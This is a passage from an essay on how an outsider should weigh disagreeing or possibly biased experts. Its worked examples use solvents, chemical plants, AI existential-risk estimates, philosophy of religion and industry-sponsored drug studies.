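|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 20% |
| 80% | 60% | 14% |
| 40% | 5% | 56% |

In the top row, the two opinions cancel out and leave the outsider's estimate at 20%, which may be high enough to worry about. The split is mildly reassuring if toxicologists warn readily, because both would probably have warned if the solvent were harmful. If they rarely warn, even one warning is alarming.

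Sandman argues that disagreement among experts is normal on any question a field has not settled, though some people take it as a sign that the danger must be serious. The experts may also be disagreeing about whether a risk is one in a thousand or one in a million. A small panel can make an eccentric fear look widespread. *Use of Technical Expert Panels* (Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues, 1998) describes an earthquake study in which one expert was certain that earthquakes of the highest intensity on the scale would strike throughout the northeastern United States. On a panel of five, averaging would put the probability at 20% or more, even if the other four said zero. Budnitz and colleagues suggest asking the whole panel, including the outlier, how many specialists in the field would agree with the outlier. If the answer is one in a hundred, that view should get a weight of 1%.

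A minority of experts who give a high estimate can matter when the harm is grave. If one in ten equally credible experts puts the chance of a disaster at 10% and the rest put it at zero, the average is 1%, which can be enough to justify expensive precautions.

### Combining 10% and 0.1%

Suppose that half the experts on a chemical plant put the chance of a disastrous leak at 10%, and the other half put it at 0.1%. The ordinary average, or arithmetic mean, is 5.05%. Another common method is the geometric mean of the odds. The odds are 1 to 9 and 1 to 999, and the square root of their product is:

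√(1/9 × 1/999) ≈ 1/94.8

Odds of 1 to 94.8 are a probability of about 1.04%, roughly a fifth of the ordinary average.

*Average probabilities, not log odds* defends the arithmetic mean. The mean is exactly right if one group has a sound estimate, the other group's estimate adds nothing, and the outsider can't tell which group is which. To the outsider, the risk is then equally likely to be 10% or 0.1%. The essay also points out that averaging odds can give incoherent answers. If three experts each give 50% to a different one of three outcomes and 25% to each of the others, the method gives every outcome 32.5%, so the probabilities add up to less than 100% even though one of the outcomes must happen.

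The geometric mean treats a move from 0.1% to 1% as about as large as a move from 1% to 9%, since each multiplies the odds by about ten. This suits experts who have all weighed the whole body of evidence and would say 0.1% rather than 1% only if they had strong grounds. The geometric mean also gives the same answer whether the outsider combines the estimates before or after new evidence arrives. Suppose an inspection finds a fault that is ten times as likely if a leak is coming. The two groups should move from 10% and 0.1% to about 53% and 1%, and the geometric mean is then 9.5% in either order. The arithmetic mean gives 35% if the outsider combines the estimates before the inspection and 27% if after, because the fault is also evidence that the more worried group was right. Anyone who averages afterwards therefore has to give that group more weight.

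Both methods fail when experts have separate evidence. *Average probabilities, not log odds* gives the example of two experts who start at 10% and each find independent evidence that moves them to 25%. Each piece of evidence has a likelihood ratio of 3, so the two together justify 50%, but any average of 25% and 25% is 25%.

When the harm is grave, the choice between averaging methods can determine what to do. If the leak would kill 10,000 people, the expected number of deaths is 505 using the arithmetic mean and 104 using the geometric mean. If the calmer experts say one in a million instead of 0.1%, the arithmetic mean barely changes, but the geometric mean falls to 0.03%. A few very confident optimists can therefore lower a geometric mean to almost nothing. A few pessimists can also raise an arithmetic mean a great deal. One reader of the essay imagined nine people who put the chance of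 winning a lottery at one in 100 million and a tenth who says one in ten. The arithmetic mean is about one in a hundred, which would make the ticket seem well worth buying.

Other readers replied that averaging log odds, which is the same as taking the geometric mean of the odds, had done better than averaging probabilities on the forecasting site Metaculus. That is a good reason to average log odds for ordinary forecasts, but it is weak evidence of how well the method handles very rare events. When an outsider cannot tell which group understands the plant, averaging probabilities seems the better default, because it preserves the real possibility that the worried half are right. When the outsider knows that one group is ignorant, as in the lottery, that group should get less weight. Budnitz and colleagues think equal weights make sense only if the experts are equally informed and credible,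 and either independent or about equally dependent on each other.

An outsider can also keep the estimates separate. *Four Common Simplifications of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis*, a study of river restoration, suggests that when experts' judgements differ widely, it may be best to work out what follows from each one separately.

### Why experts disagree

Sandman describes a 2015 study in which members of the public explained why experts disagree. People with little education tended to blame incompetence, and those who felt they knew the subject blamed bias. Only the most educated and able group gave the difficulty of the question as the main reason. Incompetence and bias explain some disputes, but competent and honest experts could also reach estimates of 10% and 0.1% for the plant in several ways.

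Experts may disagree because they have different data. Pielke, in *The Weaponization of "Scientific Consensus"*, discusses a survey of 184 experts on the origins of COVID-19. About 65% of them gave a research-related accident more than a 10% chance, and about 23% gave it less than 5%. But 43% had never heard of one of the key papers, and 33% said they knew a study that does not exist. Pielke concludes that expert surveys are not a shortcut to the truth. A milder conclusion is that part of the disagreement came from differences in what the experts had read. This kind of disagreement is informative because each side may know something the other should take into account, and it should shrink when they share their evidence.

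Experts who interpret the evidence identically can still start from different base rates, meaning how often they think such accidents happen in general. Suppose everyone agrees that the plant's inspection reports have a likelihood ratio of 11 in favour of a leak. An expert who compares the plant with old refineries and starts at 1% will end at 10%, while one who compares it with modern plants and starts at 0.01% will end at 0.11%. This disagreement is informative too, since it shows that the evidence is too weak to override the choice of comparison. More inspections might help, and so might an argument about which plants are similar to this one.

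Experts can seem to disagree about a risk only because they define it differently. One engineer may count any leak that kills someone, while another counts only leaks that force the town to evacuate. Their figures could then both be right, and an outsider would learn nothing about the risk from the difference between them.

Experts may also differ in how they weigh false alarms against missed dangers. *Policy relevant Results from an Expert Elicitation on the Human Health Risks*, a study of two flame retardants, contrasts an ethical case for restricting the chemicals with the view that their use should continue until there is enough proof of harm. People can hold either view however likely they think harm is, so this kind of disagreement is weak evidence about the risk itself.

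Values can also distort the estimates. During the 2017 debate over American health insurance, Sandman noticed that experts who cared most about poor people losing cover also thought the promised savings were exaggerated, while those who cared most about the savings thought few people would lose cover. It was hard to find anyone who expected both large savings and large losses of cover, though the bill could have led to both. If you can predict experts' factual estimates from their politics, those estimates are weak evidence.

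A well-run panel can separate these causes, which outsiders can rarely do by themselves. Budnitz and colleagues reviewed earlier studies of earthquake hazard and found that results often differed because of how analysts had run the studies rather than because of the science. They recommend that experts meet, discuss hypotheses, data and uncertainties separately, and explain opposing arguments back to the people who made them. The experts only have to agree on a range of probabilities that fairly represents what informed scientists think, which Budnitz and colleagues found much easier than agreeing on the hazard itself.

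### Whether widely scattered estimates are usable

Experts' estimates of the chance that artificial intelligence will cause an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction, range from effectively zero to 99%. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, attributes the low estimate to Yann LeCun and the high one to the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) lists Geoffrey Hinton and Paul Christiano at about 50%. Differences in knowledge and outlook explain some of the disagreement. Field found that the AI experts who knew least about the main ideas in AI safety were also the least worried, and that experts tended to see AI either as a tool people can control or as an agent they cannot.

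The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that governments should ignore estimates of the probability that AI will cause human extinction. There are no past cases of extinction by AI, or even close ones, and nobody has a theory of AI comparable to the physics that astronomers use to estimate the risk from large asteroids. Forecasters therefore have to rely on personal judgement, and Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good forecasting record can't show that this judgement is reliable. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, except that one of them never gives a figure below 1%. With a standard scoring rule, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show reliably which forecaster was better.

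Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a government that restricts people's freedom must give them a justification that reasonable people could not reject, and that a guess does not meet this standard. They therefore oppose restrictions on AI development, and they think such restrictions would probably increase the risk.

The obvious reply is that governments have to decide anyway, and their decisions imply an estimate of the risk. Suppose a safety measure costs $10 billion and would remove a tenth of the risk of a harm valued at $10 trillion. The measure is worth its cost if the risk is above 1%, so a government that rejects it as too expensive is acting as if the risk were lower, even if no one has written down a number. A reader commenting on the essay made a similar point, that if the forecasts are so unreliable, it is hard to see how its authors can be confident that restrictions are unnecessary.

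Narayanan and Kapoor give a better answer to this in *AI as Normal Technology*, a later essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They say that the policies' effects are as uncertain as the risk, and that even the direction of those effects is unclear. If nobody knows whether a restriction would make a catastrophe more or less likely, no estimate of the catastrophe's probability can settle whether to adopt it. But this is an objection to particular policies. Neither it nor the argument about freedom shows that scattered estimates are useless for choosing measures whose effects people understand better.

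Their own proposal is to prefer policies, such as early warning systems and whistleblower protection, that help, or at least do no harm, even if the assumptions behind them turn out to be wrong. Pielke likewise wants climate policy to work across the whole range of scientific views, not just the central one. Both proposals require some idea of the range of expert views. If credible estimates of a risk run from 0.1% to 10%, a measure worth taking at any risk above 0.01% is justified on every estimate, and one that requires a risk of 50% is justified on none. The disagreement matters only for measures whose threshold lies between 0.1% and 10%.

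## The bias objection, premise by premise

A range of expert estimates is useful only if the experts' opinions depend at least partly on the facts. Someone who thinks a whole field tends to overstate the risk will want to lower every figure in the range, or ignore the range altogether. People usually put this objection in a single sentence, such as "they would say that, because their funding depends on it." Written in full, it has two premises and two conclusions.

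1. Something other than the facts pushes these researchers towards concern.
2. The push is strong enough that they would be concerned even if there were no danger.
3. Therefore, their concern is no evidence of danger.
4. Therefore, there is no good reason to worry.

The same argument works against researchers who reassure. Suppose a solvent's manufacturer employs ten toxicologists, who all call it safe. Their salaries push them towards saying so, and they would say so even if the solvent were harmful. Their agreement is therefore no evidence of safety, so there is no good reason to think the solvent safe. Many people find one of these arguments obvious and the other insulting, depending on whom they already trust. The facts about motives may well differ between the two cases, but the reasoning is the same, so it can't fail in only one of them.

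### Motives and effects

Goldman lists interests among the evidence that a novice can use to choose between experts. If two people contradict each other and only one has a reason to lie, a listener should trust that one less. Goldman adds that interests can distort sincere opinions. An expert witness whom defence lawyers hire repeatedly has a financial interest in testifying strongly for the defence, and may still believe the testimony. Interests are also among the easier things for a novice to find out about, since learning who paid for a study requires no expertise in its subject.

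But showing that experts have a motive for bias doesn't show that the motive affected their conclusions. Goldman cites a 1999 study of reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the reports sponsored by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. The companies' money may have distorted the conclusions, or the companies may have paid mainly for trials of drugs that already looked promising, in which case all the reports could be accurate.

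An accuser would also need to know about anything that tends to counteract the expert's bias. Ballantyne (2015) calls this an enlightening factor in *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)*, and illustrates it with an example borrowed from another philosopher, David Christensen. At a high-school music contest, you think that Kirsten played much better than Aksel, and the man next to you thinks the opposite. Then you find out that he is Aksel's father. You can reasonably discount his opinion, because parents are rarely impartial about their own children. Ballantyne then adds that the father is a professional contest judge, with special training in avoiding bias towards his own students. Once you know this, his being Aksel's father no longer shows that his judgement is biased.

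So an accuser needs good reason to think that a factor usually biases judgements of this kind and that it applies to this person. The accuser must also have looked properly for anything that might counteract it. People who accuse researchers of bias often skip this step. A toxicologist may get larger grants if solvents turn out to be dangerous, but may also have rivals who would be glad to expose a false alarm.

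*Epistemic responsibility in the face of a pandemic* argues for trusting consensus because several people's perspectives can neutralise the biases of each. This works less well when the experts, even rival ones, share a bias. Goldman thinks that a bias affecting a whole discipline matters more than an individual's financial interest, partly because it is so hard for a novice to see. The discipline may have excluded people who would have noticed certain evidence. Its members may also habitually exaggerate how strongly their evidence supports their findings, especially to outsiders, because they compete with neighbouring fields for money and recognition.

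This is a serious difficulty for anyone who relies on experts, but it doesn't establish the objection's first premise. If a novice couldn't see a shared bias where one existed, the novice also can't conclude from suspicion alone that one exists. Deciding whether a particular field leans one way takes evidence about that field.

### What a biased field's concern is worth

If the field does lean towards alarm, how much evidence its concern provides depends on the size of that bias. In the table below, the outsider initially gives the risk a 10% chance of being real.

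| Field | Chance of concern if the risk is real | Chance of concern if it is not | Probability of the risk after concern | Probability of the risk after calm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased | 80% | 20% | 31% | 2.7% |
| Biased towards alarm | 98% | 70% | 13.5% | 0.7% |
| Biased towards calm | 30% | 2% | 62.5% | 7.4% |
| Concerned whatever the facts | 98% | 98% | 10% | 10% |

The field biased towards alarm satisfies the objection's second premise on any ordinary reading, because its researchers would probably be concerned even if there were no danger. Their concern is still evidence of danger, though weak, with a likelihood ratio of 1.4. As with the toxicologist's warnings about the solvent, it would be no evidence at all only if the researchers were equally likely to be concerned whether or not there was a danger, as in the bottom row. The objector would therefore have to show that nothing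 the researchers find in the laboratory affects whether they are worried. That is a much stronger claim than saying they have a motive to exaggerate.

This gives the researchers' defenders limited support, because concern from the field biased towards alarm raises the outsider's estimate by only 3.5 percentage points, compared with about 21 for concern from the unbiased field. An objector who argued for heavily discounting the biased field's concern, rather than ignoring it, would be right.

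Biased opinion can also carry more information than a yes-or-no table suggests. A bathroom scale that always reads three kilograms too high still shows whether someone has gained weight. Similarly, if a field exaggerates every danger by a similar amount, an outsider can still learn from it which of two solvents is more dangerous. An outsider who knows roughly how large the exaggeration is can subtract it.

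Calling a field biased in this sense does not have to be an accusation. Thomas Kelly, in the book *Bias* (2022), distinguishes the pejorative sense of the word, which criticises a person or belief, from the innocuous sense in which a coin or a method of predicting the weather can be biased. Toxicologists might lean towards alarm because they think missing a poison is worse than restricting a harmless chemical, much as people put up with a smoke detector that goes off when they burn toast. This is not dishonest, but an outsider who wants to know the probability of harm should discount their warnings just as much as if money had caused the bias.

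Mizrahi makes a more sweeping argument from bias in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*. Mizrahi argues that experts are not free of the cognitive biases that affect novices, so we cannot appeal to such freedom to justify treating their judgement as evidence. For instance, the framing of a case still affects judges who specialise in an area of law, and professional philosophers give different moral verdicts on hypothetical cases depending on the order in which they read them.

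These findings are a good reason not to expect training to remove bias. But a biased expert's opinion can still be evidence, as the second row of the table illustrates. The findings also give little support to the first premise of the bias objection. The objection requires a bias that pushes most of a field towards concern, but an order effect can push a philosopher either way, depending on which case comes first.

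### Testimony against interest

In the table, the estimate changes most when a field's opinion goes against its bias. The estimate falls from 10% to 0.7% when the field biased towards alarm is calm, a much larger drop than if an unbiased field were calm. It rises to 62.5% when the field biased towards calm is concerned, about twice as high as concern from an unbiased field would raise it.

Testimony generally counts for more when the speaker had a motive to say the opposite. If the manufacturer's toxicologists are biased towards reassurance, they will often stay quiet about a real harm, but they will hardly ever report one that doesn't exist. According to the figures in the table, they are 15 times as likely to report a harm when it is real as when it isn't.

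Anyone who says that toxicologists raise the alarm about nearly everything should therefore be unusually confident that the solvents toxicologists call safe are safe. Someone who dismisses both their warnings and their reassurances is claiming that toxicologists' opinions have nothing to do with the facts. That is a different claim from saying they lean towards alarm, and it needs its own evidence.

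The 0.7% figure applies only when the field as a whole is unconcerned about the risk, so one unconcerned toxicologist chosen by an interested party isn't enough to support it.

An outsider can also easily misjudge where someone's interest lies. Suppose the manufacturer's patent on its old solvent has expired, competitors now sell the solvent more cheaply, and the manufacturer has just patented a replacement. If it then announces that the old solvent causes liver damage, an outsider who doesn't know these facts may think the announcement goes against its interest. The announcement might be true, but the manufacturer would have a reason to make it even if it were false.

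### Undercutting a reason and rebutting a conclusion

There may still be good reason to worry even if the objector is right about everything so far and the experts' concern is worth nothing as evidence.

Philosophers distinguish two ways in which new evidence can count against a belief. In an example from *Higher-Order Defeat Is Object-Independent* (2016), Bob believes that all swans are white because he has seen many white swans. Then he learns that there is a black swan. This rebuts his belief, because it is evidence that the belief is false. If he had learned instead that a film crew had painted all the swans he saw, that would have undercut his belief by taking away his reason for it, but it would not have been evidence that any swan is black.

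Evidence of bias undercuts a warning, which means it takes away a reason for believing in the danger without being evidence of safety. In the bottom row of the table, an outsider who hears the worthless warning stays at 10%, and a 10% chance of serious harm is reason enough to worry. To conclude that there is "no good reason to worry," the objector needs some evidence that the solvent is safe. The same holds for the mirror argument. A newspaper that exposes the manufacturer's toxicologists as paid mouthpieces has shown that nobody should be reassured by them, but not that the solvent is poisonous.

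However, if the outsider's starting figure of 10% came from earlier warnings by the same researchers, discounting their testimony means lowering that figure too.

The genetic fallacy is concluding that a claim is false because of where it came from. A related mistake is the fallacious kind of ad hominem argument, which attacks a person instead of answering their argument. Suppose an engineer publishes a calculation showing that a bridge will fail under heavy lorries, and the engineer's brother owns a construction company that would probably win the contract for a new bridge. If the city had only the engineer's word, the brother's interest would be highly relevant. But the city also has the calculation, which another engineer can check for mistakes. Whether it contains any doesn't depend on the brother's business.

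Facts about the speaker therefore matter to the extent that the listener is relying on trust. An outsider who discounts the experts' testimony can still use the first-order evidence, but that evidence may be biased too. Most of it reaches the outsider through the same researchers, who decided which experiments to run and which results to publish. If they tested the solvent on rats ten times and published only the three experiments in which the rats fell ill, the published evidence is biased even though each paper is accurate. The outsider should discount evidence heavily when it depends on choices nobody else can see, and only slightly when critics have had the full data and a reason to look for mistakes.

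### When a belief's history counts against it

A more careful objector can avoid the genetic fallacy by saying only that the researchers' history makes their belief unreliable. Philosophers call such arguments debunking arguments and disagree about when they work.

Not every causal explanation of a belief is a reason to doubt it. White (2010), in *You just believe that because*, gives the example of believing that Tom's new baby is a boy because you remember that the baby's name is Owen. The memory both causes the belief and is a good reason for it. An objector may say that toxicologists are worried only because they have spent twenty years among other toxicologists. But they also read the studies during those years, so the explanation doesn't yet show whether their worry comes from bias or from what they learned.

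Other explanations are more troubling. *Irrelevant Influences* (Vavova 2016) discusses the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate school. Cohen later noticed that philosophers of his generation from Oxford tended to accept the analytic/synthetic distinction, which separates statements true by meaning alone from those true because of how the world is. Philosophers from Harvard tended to reject it, although both groups knew the same arguments. Cohen suspected that he believed in the distinction because he had gone to Oxford, and having gone to Oxford is no reason to think the distinction sound.

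Everyone has beliefs that depend on where they grew up or studied, and if any such influence were enough to discredit a belief, hardly any belief would be credible. Vavova avoids this result by separating influences that make error possible from those that make it probable. In one of her examples, you take part in an experiment and read data that convince you that pet therapy helps chronically ill elderly patients. Afterwards, the experimenters tell you that half the participants had first watched a video with hidden cues, which primed them to interpret the data in a particular way. They won't tell you which half you were in. You should now be less confident, because there is a 50% chance that you were primed. Somebody may once have primed the experimenters too, but they have no particular reason to think so, and they can stay as confident as they were.

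Vavova concludes that people should revise a belief to the extent that they have good independent reason to think they are mistaken. A reason is independent if it does not rely on the disputed belief or on the arguments for it. Vavova rejects the stricter rule that people must revise a belief unless they have independent reason to think they are *not* mistaken. Nobody could meet that standard for all their beliefs at once, so it leads to general scepticism.

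Vavova's principle is about doubting one's own beliefs, but it is also a fair standard for doubting other people's. The possibility that researchers are biased becomes a reason to discount their warnings only once there is evidence that the bias is likely. Researchers don't have to prove they are unbiased before their warnings count.

The principle also excludes a common way of arguing for bias: "The solvent is obviously harmless, so something must be distorting their judgement." Ballantyne calls this reasoning dogmatic, because it would let anyone dismiss any opponent, including one who knows far more. He makes an exception when the evidence against an opponent is overwhelming, as it is with members of the Flat Earth Society who know about the photographs from space. Kelly is more sympathetic to such reasoning and thinks our views about a topic can sometimes rationally affect whom we regard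 as biased about it. If Kelly is right, a chemist who has examined the solvent may be entitled to infer bias from what looks like an inexplicable mistake, but a novice with no firm opinion about the solvent is not.

### Whether the objector is biased too

The person who makes the objection may also have something to gain. A company may want to keep selling the solvent, a taxpayer may not want to pay for the clean-up, and a homeowner may not want to believe their garden is contaminated. People are also bad at judging who is biased, even when they have no money at stake.

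Psychologists call one form of this the bias blind spot, the tendency to see bias much more readily in others than in oneself. Ballantyne reviews research on it by Emily Pronin and others and describes three causes. People judge others by their actions but themselves by looking inward, where most biases leave no trace. They also assume that they see the world more or less as it is, so they conclude that a well-informed person who disagrees with them must be biased. In one experiment, American and Canadian students who opposed the invasion of Iraq saw self-interest as a stronger influence on the US president than students who supported it did. Finally, people like to think well of themselves. In a survey from the 1970s, 94% of college teachers rated their own work as above average.

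Ballantyne compares the situation to that of a pilot flying a small aircraft above 10,000 feet. The pilot knows that lack of oxygen at that height impairs people's reasoning without their noticing. After calculating how much fuel is left, the pilot feels clear-headed, but that feeling is no evidence that the calculation is right. Rechecking it with the same brain wouldn't help, though an oxygen detector would. The comparable remedies for bias aren't very good. One popular technique is to argue against your own first judgement, but people who try hard to do this often become more convinced that they were right.

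Ballantyne concludes that people would like to dismiss their opponents as biased more often than they have good grounds to. This applies to anyone who has decided that a field is alarmist because its members seem like the type, and it applies equally to researchers. If a toxicologist looks for bias in themselves and sincerely reports finding none, that gives an outsider almost no evidence that they are unbiased.

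An objector's own bias is not a good reason to reject the bias objection. If the objector has published data showing that a field's warnings rise and fall with its funding, those data are as good as anyone else's. But the research on the blind spot is a good reason to give less weight to an objector's mere impression of what motivates the researchers.

An outsider who can't tell whether the accusation of bias is true can include that doubt in the calculation. Suppose there is an even chance that a field is unbiased or biased towards alarm, with the same figures as in the table. On average, the field then has an 89% chance of voicing concern if the risk is real and a 45% chance if it is not. If the field voices concern, the outsider's estimate of the probability that the risk is real rises from 10% to 18%. The probability that the field is biased also rises, from 50% to 74%, because biased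 fields voice concern more often. The outsider should therefore become both more worried about the risk and more suspicious of the researchers, although people tend to treat these as opposite reactions.

### Counting only those who would gain from refuting it

Socol, Shaki and Yanovskiy (2019), in *Interests, Bias, and Consensus in Science and Regulation*, propose a rule that would spare policymakers these judgements. They would count a scientific claim as proper consensus only if people who would directly benefit from disproving it also accept it. If everyone in the consensus benefits from it, they would have policymakers consult specialists in neighbouring fields.

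They also argue that public money creates interests too. Officials generally want larger budgets and wider powers, and research that finds new hazards helps them get both. This is a fair reply to anyone who worries only about corporate funding.

The rule is appealing because of the principle of testimony against interest. Radiation oncologists would like to use higher doses to treat cancer, yet they accept that high doses are dangerous. Socol and colleagues reasonably take this as a strong reason to believe it.

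As a requirement, though, the rule gives interested parties a veto. An industry could stop a consensus from counting for as long as it paid people to dispute it. In the table, when a field biased towards calm is calm, the estimate falls only from 10% to 7.4%, because such a field would probably be calm even if the risk were real. Under the rule, whether a consensus counts would depend on that nearly worthless opinion. Socol and colleagues say that the harm of smoking passes their test because industry-funded research has not challenged it. But cigarette companies publicly disputed for decades that smoking causes cancer, and governments applying the rule in those years would have concluded that there was no proper consensus. *Tobacco Company Efforts to Influence the Food and Drug Administration* describes how the industry deceived scientists and the public, and how its lawyers helped manage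 its research. In 2006 a US judge ruled that the major companies had formed a continuing illegal enterprise.

It is also unclear who would "directly benefit" from refuting a claim. Socol and colleagues give the example of stomach ulcers, which doctors for decades blamed mainly on stress and spicy food. In 1982 Barry Marshall and Robin Warren proposed that bacteria were responsible, and they later won a Nobel Prize for it. If a prize counts as a benefit, almost every consensus in science includes ambitious people who would gain from overturning it, so the rule excludes very little, and even the mistaken consensus on ulcers would have passed it. If only money counts, the rule again depends on what industry will admit.

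Socol and colleagues apply their approach to the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that any dose of radiation, however small, adds to the risk of cancer. They are very sceptical of the model and think that radiation safety specialists have a vested interest in it. As evidence, they compare two articles in the same medical reference work. The one on medical imaging, by radiation safety specialists, relies entirely on the model, while the one on radiotherapy, by an oncologist, never mentions it. Bias could explain the difference, but so could the subject matter. Radiotherapy doses are several orders of magnitude higher than imaging doses, so a theory about the effects of tiny doses is much less relevant to an article on radiotherapy.

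Asking specialists in neighbouring fields is still good advice, since they are less likely to share a field's assumptions, but they can have interests of their own. Oncologists who use radiation every day may prefer to think that small doses are harmless, while safety specialists may prefer to think they are harmful.

Socol and colleagues suspect bias on both sides of the debate over second-hand smoke, with political pressure to find harm and industry money to deny it. *Going Smoke Free*, a review of a British Medical Association booklet, agrees that biases can make particular studies overestimate or underestimate the harm. It recommends appraising all the research together instead of picking out single studies, and it points to consistent findings on lung cancer among people who have never smoked but have breathed other people's smoke. An outsider can give weight to that consistency even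 if the tobacco companies don't agree.

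## Where bias comes from and which way it runs

Experts in a field can lean towards alarm or calm because of who chose to join it, even before anyone pays or pressures them. This selection effect is harder to notice than a conflict of interest, because everyone in the field may be honest and have nothing to gain.

### Who goes into AI research

In *Selection bias from optimistic experts*, the research group AI Impacts applies this idea to forecasts of when AI will match human abilities. By "optimistic" it means expecting fast progress, whatever the consequences. It reasons that a person's forecast depends partly on what they know about AI and partly on other things, such as temperament. People who already expect fast progress are more likely to make a career of AI, so experts will tend to give earlier dates than randomly chosen people who had learned just as much. The effect should be stronger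 among researchers in artificial general intelligence (AGI), the subfield that aims directly at human-level machines, since few people would join it if they thought success was centuries away.

AI Impacts tested this using a collection of published predictions compiled by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on the dangers of advanced AI. The median AGI researcher expected human-level AI to arrive about two decades earlier than the median AI researcher outside that subfield, who expected it several decades earlier than people outside AI. The groups were small. The statements made since 2000 came from 13 AGI researchers, 16 other AI researchers, 6 futurists and 6 others.

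AI Impacts treats these gaps as rough upper limits on the bias and attributes most of each gap to the smaller, more selected group. Suppose 10 of 100 researchers work on AGI and on average predict 2030, while the other 90 on average predict 2050, so the average for all 100 is 2048. If the two groups are equally well informed and differ only in temperament, the AGI researchers' average is 18 years earlier than the overall average and the others' is 2 years later.

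But the AGI researchers may have known more. AI Impacts admits that this explanation is hard to rule out, and that the gap is therefore not strong evidence of bias. It still concludes that published predictions were probably too early, by something like decades.

Later evidence counts against that conclusion. Joe Benton recently left the safety team at Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude. His *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026) says that AI agents smarter than any living human may exist within the next couple of years. Benton belongs to the group that AI Impacts would expect to give early dates, so his forecast can't refute the charge by itself. Stronger evidence comes from people who expected slow progress and have changed their minds. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, thought for decades that any catastrophic risk was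 remote. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), he recalls realising, when ChatGPT came out, that the technology was much more advanced than he and many others in the field had assumed. AI Impacts' own surveys also moved towards earlier dates. In 2022, AI researchers gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task by 2060, and a year later the date was 2047.

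Fast progress led forecasters to bring their forecasts forward. If an optimistic temperament had made the first forecasts decades too early, slow progress should have pushed later ones back. Optimists may still have been more likely to join the field, but people also join a field because they noticed something true about it before others did.

People can also expect fast progress without fearing it, and most who go into AI seem to like it. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) analyses answers that 4,260 AI researchers gave in summer 2024. About 87% thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks, compared with 57% of the British public in a separate survey. Only 9% thought the risks were greater, compared with 28% of the public. When asked what one thing worried them most, 3% of the researchers named an existential risk. This doesn't show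 how likely researchers thought such a risk was, since someone who worries most about misinformation may still put the chance of extinction at 5%.

Selection at Anthropic worked the other way. Nolan (2026) reports in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* that most of the company's early employees came from the AI safety community. Many also belonged to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement whose members came to rank AI among the most neglected risks. So selection probably makes AI researchers as a whole too calm and AI safety researchers too worried. An outsider who hears what "AI experts" think needs to know which group the speaker means.

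The group used as a neutral comparison may also be self-selected. A professional forecaster who becomes convinced that AI is dangerous may leave forecasting to work on AI safety. The remaining forecasters would then be less worried about AI on average, even though none of them had changed their minds.

### Philosophers of religion

Events have partly shown whose AI forecasts were too early or too late, but nothing comparable will settle whether God exists. In a 2009 survey by the philosophers David Bourget and David Chalmers, about 72% of specialists in the philosophy of religion accepted or leaned towards theism, compared with about 15% of philosophers overall. This difference is considerable evidence for theism if it arises because the specialists know the arguments best, but hardly any if it arises because religious people are more likely to enter the field.

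The philosopher Helen De Cruz tried to separate these explanations in *Religious Beliefs and Philosophical Views* (2018) and related surveys by asking specialists why they had entered the field and whether their beliefs had changed since. Many had taken up the subject because of their faith. Among those who had changed their minds, more had moved away from theism than towards it. Selection therefore seems to explain most of the difference, and training may even have reduced it.

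More specialists could leave theism than adopt it simply because more entered the field as theists, so the count alone doesn't show that the arguments favour atheism. Suppose 80 theists and 20 non-theists enter the field. If 10% of the theists lose their belief and 25% of the non-theists become theists, 8 people leave theism and only 5 join it, even though the non-theists were two and a half times as likely to change. An outsider would need to know both rates, and also whether people who lose their faith tend to leave the field, because a survey of specialists would miss them.

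When experts change their minds about a risk after training in their field, that is better evidence than the number of experts who believe in the risk. Bengio, for example, became worried about AI after decades of work in the field. The worry of Anthropic's early employees is weaker evidence, since many of them were worried before they joined.

### Who pays

Interests can influence people after they have joined a field, and the best data on this come from medicine. In the 1999 study that Goldman cites, Mark Friedberg and colleagues examined 44 published analyses of whether new cancer drugs were worth their cost. Drug companies had paid for 20 and non-profit organisations for 24. One company-funded analysis (5%) and nine non-profit ones (38%) reached unfavourable conclusions. These numbers are so small that if three more of the company-funded analyses had been unfavourable, the 5% would have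 been 20%.

Larger samples show a difference in the same direction, but its size varies. *Industry-sponsored economic studies in oncology vs studies sponsored by nonprofit organisations* (Hartmann, Knoth and colleagues, 2003) reviewed 150 economic studies of cancer care and found that sponsor type was related to the conclusions about cost. *Characteristics of Cost-effectiveness Studies for Oncology Drugs Approved in the United States* covers 254 analyses of drugs approved between 2015 and 2020. The odds of a drug being judged cost-effective were 41 times as high in company-funded analyses as in unfunded ones, with a margin of error from 12 to 262.

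A much bigger dataset shows a much smaller effect. *Facilitating bias in cost-effectiveness analysis* describes a study of 8,192 analyses from all areas of medicine. Of the industry-funded analyses, 78.7% reported a cost below $50,000 per extra year of healthy life, compared with 65.4% of the others, an odds ratio of about 2.

The fullest summary, *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017), combined 75 papers that compared studies of drugs and medical devices by sponsor. Company-funded studies were 1.27 times as likely to report that the product worked and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. Only four papers provided data on harms, which matter most to someone judging a warning. The corresponding ratio was 1.37, but the data were compatible with ratios from 0.64 to 2.93.

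Ratios like these alone can't show whether companies distort research or choose better products to study. In the table's invented figures, 80% of company-funded studies and 60% of non-profit studies are favourable, a ratio close to the one Lundh and colleagues found.

| Sponsor | Share of studied drugs that are good | Chance of a favourable conclusion if the drug is good | Chance if it is not | Share of conclusions that are favourable | Chance that a drug with a favourable conclusion is good |
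|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-profit | 50% | 90% | 30% | 60% | 75% |
| Company that chooses better drugs | 83% | 90% | 30% | 80% | 94% |
| Company that bends its conclusions | 50% | 98% | 62% | 80% | 61% |

If the company chooses better drugs, an outsider should trust its favourable conclusions more than the non-profit's. If the company bends its conclusions, the outsider should trust them less. The share of favourable conclusions is the same in both cases.

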